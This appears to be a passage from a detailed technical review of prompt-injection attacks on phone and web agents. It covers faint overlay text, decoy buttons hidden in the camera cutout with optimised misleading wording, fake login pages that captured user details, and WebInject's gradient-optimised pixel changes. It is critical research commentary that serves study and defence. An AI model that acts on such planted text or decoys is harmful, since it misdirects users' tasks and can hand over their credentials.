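| 5% | 13 levels | 20 of 20 each | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 8%, 10% and 20% | 20 to 51 levels | 20 of 20 each | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The models failed in only 4 of 600 trials. Three of the failures came from AutoGLM-Phone, a 9-billion-parameter model optimised mainly for Chinese. Even the faintest text was so easy to read that the test couldn't show at what opacity the models start to fail, and raising the opacity could hardly improve the results.

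The second column gives the largest difference each opacity can produce, which happens with black text on white or white text on black. Zhang and colleagues don't state the text's colour or size, or what was on the screen behind it, so readers can't calculate the actual contrast. An attacker would face the same uncertainty, because the overlay's colour stays fixed while the agent moves between screens, and black text that is legible on a white page would vanish on a dark menu.

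The paper also doesn't give the prompt the researchers gave the models. A request to transcribe everything on the screen would make a model search for text, while an agent in the middle of a task is looking for the next button. The sentence was also short and made of common words, so a model that recognised most of the letters could have guessed the rest, which would be harder with an email address or a string of digits.

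### What 20 out of 20 supports

If a model reads the sentence with probability p on each independent trial, it succeeds 20 times in a row with probability p^20, which is 2.5% when p is about 0.83. The usual 95% confidence interval for 20 successes out of 20 therefore starts at 83%, and a model that fails on one screen in eight could still get a perfect score. The interval starts at 75% for 19 successes and at 68% for 18. A model would need about 370 successes without a failure to raise the lower limit to 99%.

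There are also too few errors to rank the models at 2% opacity. If AutoGLM-Phone and GPT-4o were equally good and made two errors between them in 40 trials, AutoGLM-Phone would make both errors about a quarter of the time by chance.

Reading the text 68% of the time may still be enough for an attacker, because the agent takes a new screenshot after every action and the overlay can stay in place throughout. If the model's errors were independent, it would miss the text in three consecutive screenshots only about 3% of the time.

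Running 20 trials with one sentence mostly measures how much the model's answers vary from run to run. It gives little evidence of how the result would change with another sentence, font, language or background, for which the sample size is closer to one than to 20. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their trials show that the attacks are feasible, not how often they would work in everyday use. Testing 20 different sentences on 20 different screens would have taken the same number of trials and supported a much broader conclusion.

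### Thresholds for brightness and tint

In an appendix, the researchers come closer to finding the models' limits. They lowered the difference between the hidden content and its background to find the smallest difference, in levels, at which each model succeeded at all. They tested ordinary blended text, which differs from its background in brightness, and text and icons hidden in chrominance.

Image software can store a colour as one brightness value, Y, and two chrominance values, Cb and Cr. In the version that most software uses, it converts them back as follows:

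red = Y + 1.402 × (Cr − 128)

green = Y − 0.344 × (Cb − 128) − 0.714 × (Cr − 128)

blue = Y + 1.772 × (Cb − 128)

A one-level change in Cb shifts blue by about two levels and barely affects green. A one-level change in Cr shifts red and green by about one level each, in opposite directions.

The table gives the smallest difference, in levels, at which any attempt succeeded. Brackets show the success rate at that difference if it was below 100%.

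| Model | Text, blended | Text, Cb | Text, Cr | Text, both | Icon, Cb | Icon, Cr | Icon, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 (35%) | 2 (75%) | 1 (80%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 2 (10%) | 1 (30%) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GLM-4V | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 2 (30%) | 6 (15%) | 3 (20%) | 2 (10%) | 21 (35%) | 15 (15%) | 15 (5%) |

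Four models read blended text in every trial when it differed from the background by one level, the smallest difference an ordinary screenshot can hold. AutoGLM-Phone came last or joint last in every column, which is better evidence of a weakness than its three errors in the opacity test. It needed a difference of 15 levels in Cb and 11 in Cr to read the text every time.

In 17 of the 42 combinations, a model's success rate rose from 0% to 100% between one level and the next, assuming the researchers tried every level. Chance errors would normally produce some intermediate rates. The jumps suggest that a model usually produces the same answer when shown the same image again. If so, 20 repeats provide much less information than 20 independent trials.

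Icons generally needed a larger difference than text. Claude Opus 4.5 read text at a difference of 2 levels in Cb but needed 15 to identify an icon. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the gap, and their descriptions of the icons conflict. According to the main text, they hid the logo of the messaging app WeChat in a blank white image, but according to a note in the appendix, the icons were QR codes. The revised paper still has an "x" where the number of attacks should be, so one of the descriptions may be an editing mistake.

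A logo or QR code could well be harder for a model to read than the sentence. A logo consists of a few broad shapes, and in tests by Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, models performed worst relative to people on broad, faint patterns. A QR code has fine detail, but a model must get nearly all the small squares right to decode it, and it can't use knowledge of language to guess the ones it misses. Models are also trained far more on transcribing text than on either task. A test could separate these causes by hiding a word and a meaningless shape with the same stroke width and total area.

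The strength of the change can't explain the results for Cb and Cr combined. GLM-4V and Qwen3-VL-Plus identified the icon every time when Cb and Cr each changed by one level, which shifts each colour channel by at most two levels. Yet both failed when Cb alone changed by eight levels, which shifts blue by 14. The models may be unusually sensitive to that particular mixture of colours, or the combined measure may not mean what it seems to. The two models, which come from different companies, also have identical values in all seven columns. The text thresholds fit the opacity test well, but the icon thresholds need replication before anyone relies on them.

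### Reading and obeying

Zhang and colleagues describe their work as a way of delivering text to the agent. They treat wording an instruction that the model will follow as a separate problem, and they leave the optimisation of such wording out of the study. This is a reasonable limit, but because the test text was a neutral sentence with no instruction in it, the 20 out of 20 result shows only that the text reached the agent.

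The paper's summary of results doesn't clearly separate reading the overlay text from acting on it. It lists "instruction injection" as the goal of the overlay attack and marks all five agents as vulnerable, but doesn't report how often any of them changed its actions because of text at a given opacity. The five agents ran on only three models, since AppAgent, AppAgentX and MobA all used GPT-4o. The reading test included Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V, but none of the agents ran on them.

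Other parts of the study offer some evidence that agents obey planted text. In one demonstration, the researchers combined faint overlay text with an altered screenshot file and insecure code in AppAgent to run a harmless command on the computer controlling the phone. AppAgent must have acted on planted text for that to work. In related trials, four of the five agents entered planted text in all 20 attempts. But Zhang and colleagues don't state how faint the text was in either case. Their method for altering screenshot files used 20% opacity, ten times the faintest setting in the reading test, and the user would never have seen that text on the phone because the app added it after the screenshot was taken.

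In the earlier experiments with photographs, most of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested could transcribe faint instructions, but several almost never followed them. An agent may follow such instructions more often than a model answering questions about a picture, because its job is to act on what it finds on the screen, or less often, because it has a task to finish.

In another of the study's attacks, the malicious app put a fake login page over the real one. All five agents entered the user's details in all 20 trials. A person watching could have seen the page but might not have realized it was fake. Like the Fellou case, this attack shows that much of the problem would remain even if every pixel were visible to the user.

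A modest extension of the study could measure whether agents follow faint text. Researchers could give the agent an ordinary task and show it the same harmless instruction at several opacities, including fully opaque, as well as screens without the instruction. They would record the agent's actions and, in a separate run, ask the model to transcribe the screen. If an agent followed the instruction at 20% opacity but not at 2%, the transcriptions would show whether it had failed to read the fainter text or had read it but continued with its task.

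### Is text below 5% opacity invisible?

Zhang and colleagues write that text below about 5% opacity falls under the typical detection threshold in normal viewing, and they call the 2% to 5% range "strictly invisible to human vision". They cite Campbell and Robson's *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings* (1968), which doesn't support the claim.

Campbell and Robson measured the lowest contrast at which people detect stripes. They found that this threshold depends on how fine the stripes are, so their work gives no single cutoff. It also doesn't cover letters or opacity.

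In the 1968 experiments, the visibility of a striped pattern depended only on its strongest sine-wave component across a wide range of stripe widths. In stripes with sharp edges, that component has 4/π, or about 1.27, times the contrast of the stripes, so people detect sharp stripes at about 79% of the contrast that smooth ones need. They can't tell the two apart until the contrast is high enough to also reveal the finer components that make the edges sharp. Similarly, a line of faint text could appear as a grey streak at a contrast well below what people need to read it, and the streak might make a user suspicious.

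*Feasibility of a Web-Based Survey of Hallucinations and Assessment of Visual Function* describes a more direct test, in which people read letters about half a degree in size on their own monitors. A person with normal vision would score 1.95, which corresponds to a contrast of 1.1%, or 2.2% if the score uses Michelson contrast, as the paper does when describing the display's range. Black text at 2% opacity on white has a luminance contrast of 4.4%, two to four times as much. The researchers call their measurements approximate because they couldn't check each screen, but an error large enough to account for that difference would be surprising. At 5% opacity, the claim that people miss the text is far from true for letters this large.

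Phone text is smaller than the letters on most charts, but people hold phones close. According to *Unresolvable Pixels Contribute to Character Legibility*, a 9-point character seen from 30 centimetres spans about 0.6 degrees. A capital letter is roughly 70% of that height, or 0.42 degrees. By the square-root rule, this is almost exactly the smallest size at which a practised observer could recognise a letter five levels below white. Small print in black at 2% opacity would therefore be at the limit of recognition, and heading-sized text would be above it.

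Reading a whole sentence takes more contrast than naming a letter. *The impact of amblyopia, reduced viewing conditions and binocular vision on reading*, a 2026 review, notes that text at 5% contrast may be much harder to read for people with normal sight, which does not mean they can't see it. Black text on a white page has 5% contrast at a little over 2% opacity.

In the watermark test by Chen, Tian and colleagues, people succeeded at about 2% opacity, but a flicker helped them. A phone user would see such a flicker only if the overlay switched on and off.

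All this evidence comes from people who were looking for something. A user following the agent's progress on a dim screen, with no reason to expect hidden text, could easily miss small letters at 2% opacity. The claim of invisibility would be plausible if limited to such users, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test it. They say in their ethics section that no human subjects took part, and they support the claim only with the 1968 citation and an example screenshot at 3% opacity. They also seem to overestimate what people miss. They describe text at 20% opacity as inconspicuous during a brief inspection, although black text at that opacity on white has a contrast of about 40%.

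They make a similar claim about chrominance, which is more convincing for small text. Shifting Cb three levels towards yellow turns pure white into RGB (255, 255, 250). The brightness drops slightly because green is already at its maximum and can't rise to compensate, but the luminance contrast is only 0.3%. *Arabic Reading Performance With a Chromatic Acuity Chart* cites research in which colour differences helped people read when brightness contrast was low, but a tint this weak would still be very hard to see in thin strokes.

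The 15 levels that Claude Opus 4.5 needed in Cb would turn white into a pale yellow with a blue value of about 228, and the 21 levels at which AutoGLM-Phone first succeeded would lower blue to about 218. Many people would notice either change on a broad shape such as an icon.

### News coverage, revisions and responses

Press reports repeated the claim of invisibility and sometimes strengthened it. The Hacker News' *Open-Source Android AI Agents Could Let Invisible Screen Text Run Code* (2026) opens by describing text that no human eye will ever see, but later attributes the statement about detection thresholds to the paper. Antipov (2026), in *Прозрачность 2% — и телефон взломан* ("2% transparency, and the phone is hacked") on a Russian security site, says users won't notice any change at 2% to 5%. The article also says the assistant will carry out the hidden command, although the test measured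 whether it could read the text, not whether it would obey. The headline confuses transparency with opacity, since text with 2% transparency would be almost solid.

Neither article mentions human testers, and Zhang and colleagues' study had none, so any report that testers looked for the text and couldn't see it is unsupported. In a separate study, Li and colleagues ran a user test on app text twelve levels from its background, but their results don't show whether people can see Zhang and colleagues' overlays.

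The paper appeared on 1 July 2026, and a revised version followed on 14 July. Zhang told The Hacker News that the team had emailed the maintainers of the affected projects before publication and had received no reply. The researchers had first approached Tencent and Alibaba, but open-source research projects fall outside the usual scope of such companies' security teams. None of the five projects had published a security policy or a dedicated channel for reporting flaws. The Hacker News checked their code on 17 July and found that the weaknesses it looked for, in how the agents handle screenshots and commands, were still there. Zhang said the team had no evidence of anyone using the attacks outside a controlled setting.

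Fixing that code would stop an app from altering screenshot files, but the agent would still capture faint text on the screen. As partial protection against the overlay attack, the researchers suggest enhancing the contrast of screenshots before passing them to the model.

Nobody appears to have published the same reading test on models released since the study. Newer models would probably read the neutral sentence at least as well, since four of the six tested made no errors. Whether they would follow a faint instruction is much harder to predict, because developers now train models to resist prompt injections, and the study doesn't report how often models obeyed instructions at 2% opacity, which leaves no baseline for comparison.

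## App text twelve levels from its background

Zhang and colleagues counted how often models read a neutral sentence at each opacity, but not how often agents act on faint text. Li and colleagues measured agents' actions in a study that appeared in September 2026 and was revised in November. They built faint text and a decoy button into Android apps, counted how often agents pressed the button, and asked people whether they noticed the text.

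On average, agents pressed the decoy in 67.2% of tasks in running apps, and no participant mentioned the text before the researchers pointed it out. However, three of the five agents in that average never receive a screenshot, and no test showed the button without any text, so the average does not directly show the effect of faint text.

### A faint message beside a hidden button

The attacker in this study adds the text to their own app, or to a modified copy of someone else's, before releasing it. The text never changes afterwards, and the app doesn't need to detect what the user asks for or whether an agent is running.

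Faint text lets an app's publisher mislead users' agents while the app still works normally for people who use it by hand. The publisher could instead change what the real buttons do, but that would also affect those people, and they might complain.

The text comes in two pieces at the top of the screen, with a green button between them. Typically, one piece claims that the app can't be used until some step is complete, and the other presents the button as the way to complete it. Both differ from their background by 12 levels, a luminance contrast of about 10% on white and 20% on mid-grey.

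Models tend to overlook tiny or nearly transparent buttons in a screenshot, so Li and colleagues made the button conspicuous and hid it from the user in the display cutout, the hole or notch that many phones have in the screen for the front camera. On some phones and settings, a full-screen app can draw in that area. The screenshot includes what the app draws there, but the camera blocks part of it from view, so the model receives an image of a green button where the user sees mainly a lens.

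This hiding place is imperfect because the camera covers only part of the button and cutouts differ between phones. A user who followed the agent's work on a computer that mirrored the phone's screen would probably see the whole button.

### One wording for unseen requests

Li and colleagues relied on requests to the same app having a lot in common. In a journal app, nearly every request involves creating, finding, editing or deleting an entry. A false claim that the whole app is locked is relevant to all of them.

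The researchers drew up nine strategies in three groups. The first group misrepresents the state of the app, for example by claiming that the user's login has expired. The second presents the button as a quicker route to the user's goal, and the third recommends it as safer or more popular than the real controls.

For each agent and app, a language model wrote a first version of each strategy, and the researchers tried it on a sample of requests. They then gave it a score:

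score = share of requests for which the agent's first action is the decoy − λ × size of the change

The size of the change grows with the amount of added text and the number of added or altered elements, and λ sets how heavily that size is penalized. A strategy that fools the agent on 70% of requests with a 5-point penalty would score higher than one that fools it on 72% with a 10-point penalty.

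The researchers took the best strategy and removed its parts one at a time to see how the score changed. They dropped any part that lowered it. A language model then wrote several versions of each remaining part, and the researchers kept the two best combinations at each step. The whole search took about nine and a half minutes per app.

Wording chosen this way might work only on the requests used to choose it. To check, the researchers used 40% of the ordinary requests for the search and the other 60% for testing. They also tested requests the app couldn't fulfil, such as sending a text message from a note-taking app, and used none of these in the search.

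The researchers tested with new requests, but on the same agent whose feedback they had used in the search. The results therefore apply to an attacker who knows or guesses which agent people will use.

Before the researchers refined the wording, claims about the app's state worked best, succeeding 42.3% of the time on average across all five agents. Claims of a quicker route succeeded 21.4% of the time and recommendations 11.7%. Pairing a claim about the app's state with a quicker route raised the average to 69.3%, although the pairs also contained about twice as much added material. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent that misunderstands the app's state carries the mistake into its plan and its choice of action. A simpler explanation is that a claim that everything is blocked applies to every request, while an agent given a recommendation can still see a button that obviously does what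 the user asked.

### Tasks, agents and scoring

The 13 apps came from AndroidWorld, a standard set of open-source apps and tasks for testing phone agents. It has only about six tasks per app, so the researchers expanded the set to 546 tasks. A language model rewrote existing requests in different styles. A coding agent read the apps' source code and invented new requests, including some for things the apps can't do.

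In the static test, the researchers altered the agent's view of a screen and counted a success if its first action was to select the decoy. In the dynamic test, they built the changes into installable apps, ran them on phones or emulators, and checked whether the agent pressed the decoy within five actions. They ran each task three times and counted a success if the agent chose the decoy in at least two runs.

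The success rate was 77.4% in the static test and 67.2% in the dynamic one. Each figure is the average of 56 rates, one for each type of task with each combination of agent and model. The models were Qwen3.5-Flash, GPT-4o and Gemma 4 E4B, a small model that can run on a phone. The researchers left out the combination of AppAgent and Gemma because it completed very few tasks even without an attack.

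Of the 56 rates, 36 come from agents that read only the accessibility tree. For these agents, the researchers put the misleading words into the tree, so contrast didn't affect their results. Another agent, M3A, receives both the tree and screenshots. AppAgent is the only agent in the study that receives just screenshots.

| What the agent receives | Static test | Running apps |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree only (DroidBot-GPT, AutoDroid, T3A) | 73.2% | 61.5% |
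| Tree and screenshots (M3A) | 92.0% | 84.4% |
| Screenshots only (AppAgent) | 74.3% | 67.0% |
| All five agents | 77.4% | 67.2% |

The first three rows are calculated from the published rates. AppAgent's rate in running apps almost matches the overall average, but only because the agents that read the tree lower the average and M3A raises it.

### Screenshot-only results

| Type of request | Qwen3.5-Flash, static | Qwen3.5-Flash, running apps | GPT-4o, static | GPT-4o, running apps |
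|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.3% | 84.2% | 69.2% | 80.8% |
| Rewritten in another style | 67.7% | 56.2% | 66.4% | 61.0% |
| New, within the app's functions | 71.0% | 59.7% | 74.0% | 58.9% |
| Outside the app's functions | 89.2% | 70.8% | 80.8% | 64.6% |

AppAgent pressed the decoy in more than half the tasks in every cell. The averages in running apps were 67.7% for Qwen3.5-Flash and 66.3% for GPT-4o. Neither model was among the strongest by the time the study appeared, and the researchers didn't test the screenshot attack on a leading 2026 model.

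The original requests are the only ones on which AppAgent did worse in running apps than in the static test. The percentages fit totals of 38 tasks for Qwen3.5-Flash and 26 for GPT-4o. If those totals are right, each increase is only three tasks. Li and colleagues trace most of these increases to running apps that showed a simpler screen than the one used in the search, so the decoy had less competition. The rest came from the extra actions, since an agent that ignored the decoy at first could still press it later.

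This small group of tasks counts for a quarter of AppAgent's average. If every task counted equally, the rate in running apps would be about 65% for Qwen3.5-Flash and 63% for GPT-4o, based on task totals inferred from the percentages.

In the static test, AppAgent fell for the decoy most often when the request was outside the app's functions. No button on the screen could do what the user wanted, so the agent should have reported that the task was impossible or left the app. The decoy's success rates on these requests therefore partly measure how an agent behaves when it can't complete a task.

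However, the attack mostly worked less well in running apps. Li and colleagues examined the cases in which agents that use screenshots resisted the decoy more often there than in the static test. In 63.8% of them, the agent didn't recognise the added content, which the researchers attribute to changes in the content's contrast, size, visibility or surroundings. In 18.8%, the agent recognised the content and still chose a legitimate control, which shows that reading hidden content doesn't always change an agent's action. In most of the other cases, the agent failed to carry out the action.

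The attack's static success rate also fell as the researchers added elements to the screens of three apps. A note-taking app with hundreds of notes may therefore offer some protection.

Success in these tests means only that the agent pressed a harmless button. An agent could press it, see that nothing useful happened, and still complete the user's task. In a real attack, the consequences would depend on what the attacker made the button do and what the user had allowed the agent to do.

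### Did the faint text cause the clicks?

An agent might press a bright green button at the top of the screen regardless of the text beside it. AppAgent also works from screenshots with numbered controls, so a number on the decoy would have marked it as something to press. The researchers didn't report a test with the button alone, which they would have needed to measure how much the text contributed.

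*Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) includes examples in which icons added to screenshots drew agents' clicks away from the correct element. The affected models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three models built for operating interfaces. The researchers chose the icons to cause errors and selected examples in which the attack succeeded, so the examples don't show how often an arbitrary green button would attract a click.

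Several of Li and colleagues' other tests suggest that the text did matter. In one, they kept the button and removed one of the two messages. The attack's success rate fell from 62.1% to 50.9% against AppAgent and from 74.6% to 39.8% against M3A. In another, they had 11 language models write the text for attacks on AppAgent running on Qwen3.5-Flash, and kept the rest of the procedure the same. The success rate ranged from 55.6% to 80.3% across the 11 models. If each test used around 360 tasks, chance alone would produce a range of only about 8 points.

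If the button alone had drawn the clicks, the wording would have made little difference, so AppAgent must have read at least some of the text and been influenced by it. But the text in the static screenshots may have differed from its background by more than 12 levels. The researchers give the 12-level difference as the setting they used in the apps, and they list changes in contrast among the reasons the attack failed there.

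A recorded run in Nextcloud, a file-sharing app, comes closer to showing the whole chain in a running app. The user asked the agent to give a colleague read-only access to a document. The app showed faint text about verifying the account, and the agent pressed the decoy instead of sharing the document.

The position of the button also affected the rate. The table lists the tests that changed one part of the attack on AppAgent. The tests used different settings, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

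| What the researchers changed | AppAgent's rate of choosing the decoy |
|---|---|
| Model that wrote the text | 55.6% to 80.3% |
| One message or two | 50.9% or 62.1% |
| Button at the left, right or centre | 64.7%, 74.4% or 78.9% |
| Diameter of the cutout, from 56 to 84 pixels | 74.7% to 78.9% |
| Contrast of the text | No test |

Moving the button from the centre to the left lowered the rate by 14 points. The text surrounds the button and probably moved with it, so the drop can't be attributed to the button alone. The wording had the largest effect in the table, but nobody knows how contrast would compare.

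In *EVA*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of wording and appearance more directly, but only in plainly visible pop-ups. They first kept the words constant and varied the pop-up's size, position and text colour. Success rates ranged from 13.3% to 19.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 28.3% to 40.0% for GPT-4V. They then kept the appearance constant and used a program to rewrite the words in response to the agent's behaviour. The average success rate rose from 16.2% to 68.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 23.6% to 61.4% for GPT-4V.

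That comparison favours wording, because the program searched for effective words while the researchers tried only a few appearances. It also doesn't extend to faint text, since every pop-up was fully opaque. Lu and colleagues conclude that appearance adds little once a pop-up is visible and legible, but this doesn't settle how much appearance matters when text is barely legible.

A model can't obey a message it can't read, so contrast must matter up to some point. Zhang and colleagues found that large models nearly always read a sentence that was at most 5 levels from its background, which suggests that they can already read text at 12 levels. Darker text might then help the attacker little, and low contrast would mainly keep users from noticing the text. But models can still be less likely to obey legible text when it is faint. In the photograph experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the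 models that obeyed planted text did so less often at 25% opacity, although the text lay over a detailed picture.

The results for Gemma show why tests of M3A can't settle the question. Li and colleagues observed that small models such as Gemma often ignored the faint text, possibly because the software shrinks or compresses their images more. Yet M3A with Gemma pressed the decoy in 82% of tasks in running apps. It may have responded to the button alone, or found the misleading words in the accessibility tree, which usually lists the text an app displays.

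Contrast is easy to change on its own. *RealGUINoise* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents cope with flawed interfaces, includes low-contrast text as a separate alteration to web pages. A similar test could show AppAgent the same words and button at several contrasts, then repeat this with the button alone and with neutral words beside it. If AppAgent rarely pressed the button beside neutral words, the misleading message would be responsible for most of the clicks. The contrast at which the click rate dropped would show how faint the message could become before it stopped working.

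### What people saw

Li and colleagues tested the text on 195 people, none of whom noticed it spontaneously. Of these, 186 answered a questionnaire about a screenshot, and the other nine took part in a hands-on test.

People aged 19 to 64 answered the three-stage questionnaire, using phones from common brands, including Huawei, Apple, Xiaomi and Samsung. The researchers don't report screen brightness, viewing distance or room lighting. The head counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

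| What participants saw and were asked | Answers |
|---|---|
| A screenshot with faint text at the top; did anything seem abnormal? | 165 (88.7%) said no. 21 (11.3%) said yes, but none of them mentioned the text. |
| The same screenshot, after learning that there was text at the top; could they see it? | 69 (37.1%) said no. 40 (21.5%) saw it only after raising the brightness or zooming in. |
| The image enlarged six times; could they see the text now? | 66 (35.5%) said no. |

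The 21 people who found something abnormal mostly complained about the app's design, such as a missing back button or an odd layout. As the researchers point out, the question had probably made these people look more carefully than usual, but they still didn't report the text.

In the second stage, once people knew where to look, 37.1% couldn't see the text and 21.5% needed more brightness or a larger image. The remaining 77 people (41.4%) presumably saw it without help. In total, about 63% could see text that none of them had mentioned a moment earlier.

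The participants' eyes and the image were the same in both stages, but in the second stage they knew that there was text to find and where it was. The two stages therefore measured the difference between noticing text and detecting it in one group of people. A threshold from a vision test would have greatly overestimated how many of them would notice the text while looking at the app.

Li and colleagues conclude from the later stages that the text is highly stealthy. That fairly describes the first stage, but the second-stage answers support it only for a minority of people, since most could see the text when they tried.

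In the third stage, enlarging the image six times reduced the number of people who couldn't see the text only from 69 to 66. This is strange because larger letters need less contrast. At that size, text 12 levels below white should have had far more contrast than a person with normal sight needs to see it.

Poor eyesight is unlikely to explain why a third of the participants still saw nothing. If the app's background was dark, reflections on the phone's screen could have washed out text of any size. Some people may have used dim screens, and others may have answered without looking closely. The questionnaire service may also have compressed the image and reduced the text's contrast. The researchers could have told these explanations apart by recording the viewing conditions and including some text with slightly higher contrast that everyone should have been able to see.

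All the answers are self-reported. Nobody had to read out the words, so people who reported seeing the text may have seen only a pale smudge. Some may have said they saw it because the researchers had told them it was there. A second screenshot without the text would have shown how often that happened. Some people may also have underreported what they could see, because people who believe they can't see a letter often name it correctly when they have to guess.

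The first stage has a similar weakness. Participants were asked whether anything was abnormal, and someone who saw the pale writing but took it for part of the design could truthfully have answered no. The result therefore shows that nobody found the text suspicious enough to mention, which is nearly as useful to an attacker as nobody seeing it.

Someone watching an agent work through a task probably pays less attention to the top of the screen than someone answering a questionnaire, who is looking for faults in a still picture. But the text is a permanent part of the app, so a person who uses it every day has many chances to notice the text in different lighting.

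A screenshot also can't show whether the camera hides the button, because the image includes the area the camera covers. Only someone holding a phone can judge that, and the hands-on test had nine participants. Even if none of them had noticed the button, the 95% confidence interval for the share of users who would notice it would extend up to 34%.

The evidence on the text is much stronger. None of 186 people noticed it, so the same calculation gives an upper limit of 2% on the share of users who would, provided that those people resemble the app's users and looked at it under similar conditions. That is a small risk for an attack on one person. But in an app with 100,000 users, up to 2,000 people could still notice the text, and a single complaint with a screenshot could expose the attack for everyone.

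## WebInject and pixel changes that spell no words

Faint text in a screenshot can mislead an agent only if its model reads the words. In *WebInject* (earlier titled *EnvInjection*), Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) made web agents take an action the attacker chose, using pixel changes that contain no words. They calculated the changes from the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and the result looks like noise spread over the page. With no words to read, the model must be affected through its representation of the screenshot alone.

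### The optimisation problem

The attacker runs a web page or has broken into one, and wants visiting agents to take a particular action, such as clicking at a certain point. The agents in the study see the page only through screenshots, and they also receive a list of their previous actions. Each agent's model writes the next action as short text.

Models write text in small pieces called tokens, and the probability of a whole action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an action has ten tokens, each with a probability of 90%, the whole action has a probability of only 35%. At 99% per token, the probability of the whole action rises to 90%. The attacker therefore has to make every token of the target action nearly certain.

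Wang and colleagues looked for the pixel changes that

minimise the sum of −log P(target action, given the request, screenshot and past actions)

with no change larger than 16 levels in any channel of any pixel

The term −log P is close to zero when the target action is almost certain and grows as the action becomes less likely. It is 0.03 at a probability of 97% and 4.6 at 1%. The sum covers several likely requests, displays and invented action histories, so one set of changes can work across all of them. The 16-level limit is the same kind that Zhu set for text in photographs.

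The search starts from the unaltered page. In each round, the program computes the gradient, which is how much a slight change to each pixel value would affect the sum. It then moves all the values a little in the direction that lowers the sum and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. The researchers ran 2,500 rounds.

Small changes can have a large combined effect because a page on the study's main display has about 22 million pixel values. Suppose, as a simplification, that changing each value could shift the model's preference by the same tiny amount. Random changes would mostly cancel out, leaving a typical total of about 4,700 times that amount (the square root of 22 million). Changes that all push in the same direction would add up to 22 million times that amount. The attacker needs the gradient to find which way to change each value, and ordinary noise of the same strength doesn't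 steer an agent toward any particular action.

### A learned copy of the screenshot step

A program calculates the gradient by working backwards from the model's output and multiplying together the slopes of the steps. This works inside the model, but two earlier steps lack usable slopes.

Two image-processing steps give the search no slopes to follow. The first converts the page's original pixel values to those in the screenshot, which depends on the monitor's colour profile. The conversion software returns whole levels, so a very small change to a pixel usually leaves the output the same, and a slightly larger one makes it jump by a level. The slope is therefore either zero or undefined. The second step is resizing, which has the same problem when done with the usual image software.

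For each monitor, Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the colour conversion. They made about 16,000 examples by adding random changes to pages and recording the resulting screenshots. The network's output changes smoothly with its input, so its slope can be calculated at any point. They replaced the resizing step with a version from a machine-learning library, whose slope can also be calculated.

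The attacker doesn't need to own the monitors, because many colour profiles are public and software can simulate the conversion. The researchers used three real monitors and simulated two more.

The researchers used the network only to search for pixel changes. They measured success by putting the altered page through the real conversion, so errors in the network's imitation can lower the measured success rate.

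### Success on the model it was built for

The study used 212 real web pages and 500 written by GPT-4 Turbo, divided among blogs, shops, education, healthcare and portfolio sites. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote ten user requests for each page. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent's output matched the target action exactly, including the coordinates of a randomly chosen point.

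| Model | Generated pages | Real pages | All pages, reworded requests | Best visible pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 99.0% | 96.0% | 92.4% | 14.7% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 98.9% | 95.6% | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 99.2% | 95.3% | 92.5% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.3% | 94.7% | 91.1% | 10.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.3% | 95.0% | 92.2% | 6.2% |

(The first three columns are averages calculated from the published rates for each kind of site.)

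The pop-ups contained written instructions and a banner at the target point. The researchers wrote the pop-ups by hand but fitted the pixel changes to each model, so the pop-ups' low success rates don't show that words are a weak way to attack agents. In tests by Lu and colleagues, rewording pop-ups made them much more successful.

WebInject also triggered actions other than clicks. On the generated blogs, it made Phi-4 type a given text, press a key combination or declare the task finished in 98% to 99% of cases. Its success rate rose as the researchers raised the limit on pixel changes from 4 to 32 levels, and was close to 100% at 32.

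These rates were measured under favourable conditions. The formula allows for many requests at once, but the paper describes scoring a separate set of changes for each combination of page, request and action. The changes still worked when requests were reworded, but that test doesn't show that changes made for "find a recipe" would work when someone asks the agent to subscribe to the newsletter. The researchers also invented the agents' histories by choosing three to five actions at random, because real ones are hard to collect.

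### Other models and other screens

*WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for tools that detect prompt injections, classifies WebInject as a white-box attack, meaning the attacker has access to the model's internals. Wang and colleagues consider this realistic because many models have public weights. They didn't test closed models because pixel changes usually work well on other models only if the attacker optimises them on several models at once, and the team lacked the computing power for that.

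In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) measure transfer by calculating pixel changes on one model and showing them to an agent running on another. They propose a rival attack, also called MIRAGE, and compare it with others on 163 tasks from real websites. The original code for WebInject wasn't available, so they built their own version.

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average over six models |
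|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt WebInject | 2.6% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| MIRAGE | 8.4% | 13.2% | 10.5% |
| Visible text, direct instruction | 13.5% | 5.5% | 8.9% |
| Visible text, with a command to ignore earlier instructions | 1.8% | 12.3% | 9.7% |

Visible text, which required no knowledge of the model, worked about as well as MIRAGE and about twice as well as the rebuilt WebInject. An agent might sometimes choose the target action on an unaltered page, but Dai and colleagues don't report how often, so rates of 2% or 3% may not reflect any effect of the attack. Zhu found a similar gap between text and transferred pixel changes in photographs.

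Optimised pixel changes also depend on the screen they were designed for. Monitors differ in size, so Wang and colleagues changed only the area that all the chosen monitors would show. The attack succeeded slightly less often as they added monitors. They don't report testing it on a monitor that wasn't used in the search. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that MIRAGE becomes less effective when the agent uses a different screen resolution, and they suggest including random resizing and cropping in the search.

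Faint text needs much less preparation. Six models from several companies read Zhang and colleagues' sentence at 2% opacity, though nobody had tailored it to any of them. Li and colleagues did adapt their wording to each agent, but they only needed to watch what the agent did.

| What the attacker needs | Faint text | WebInject |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | No | Yes |
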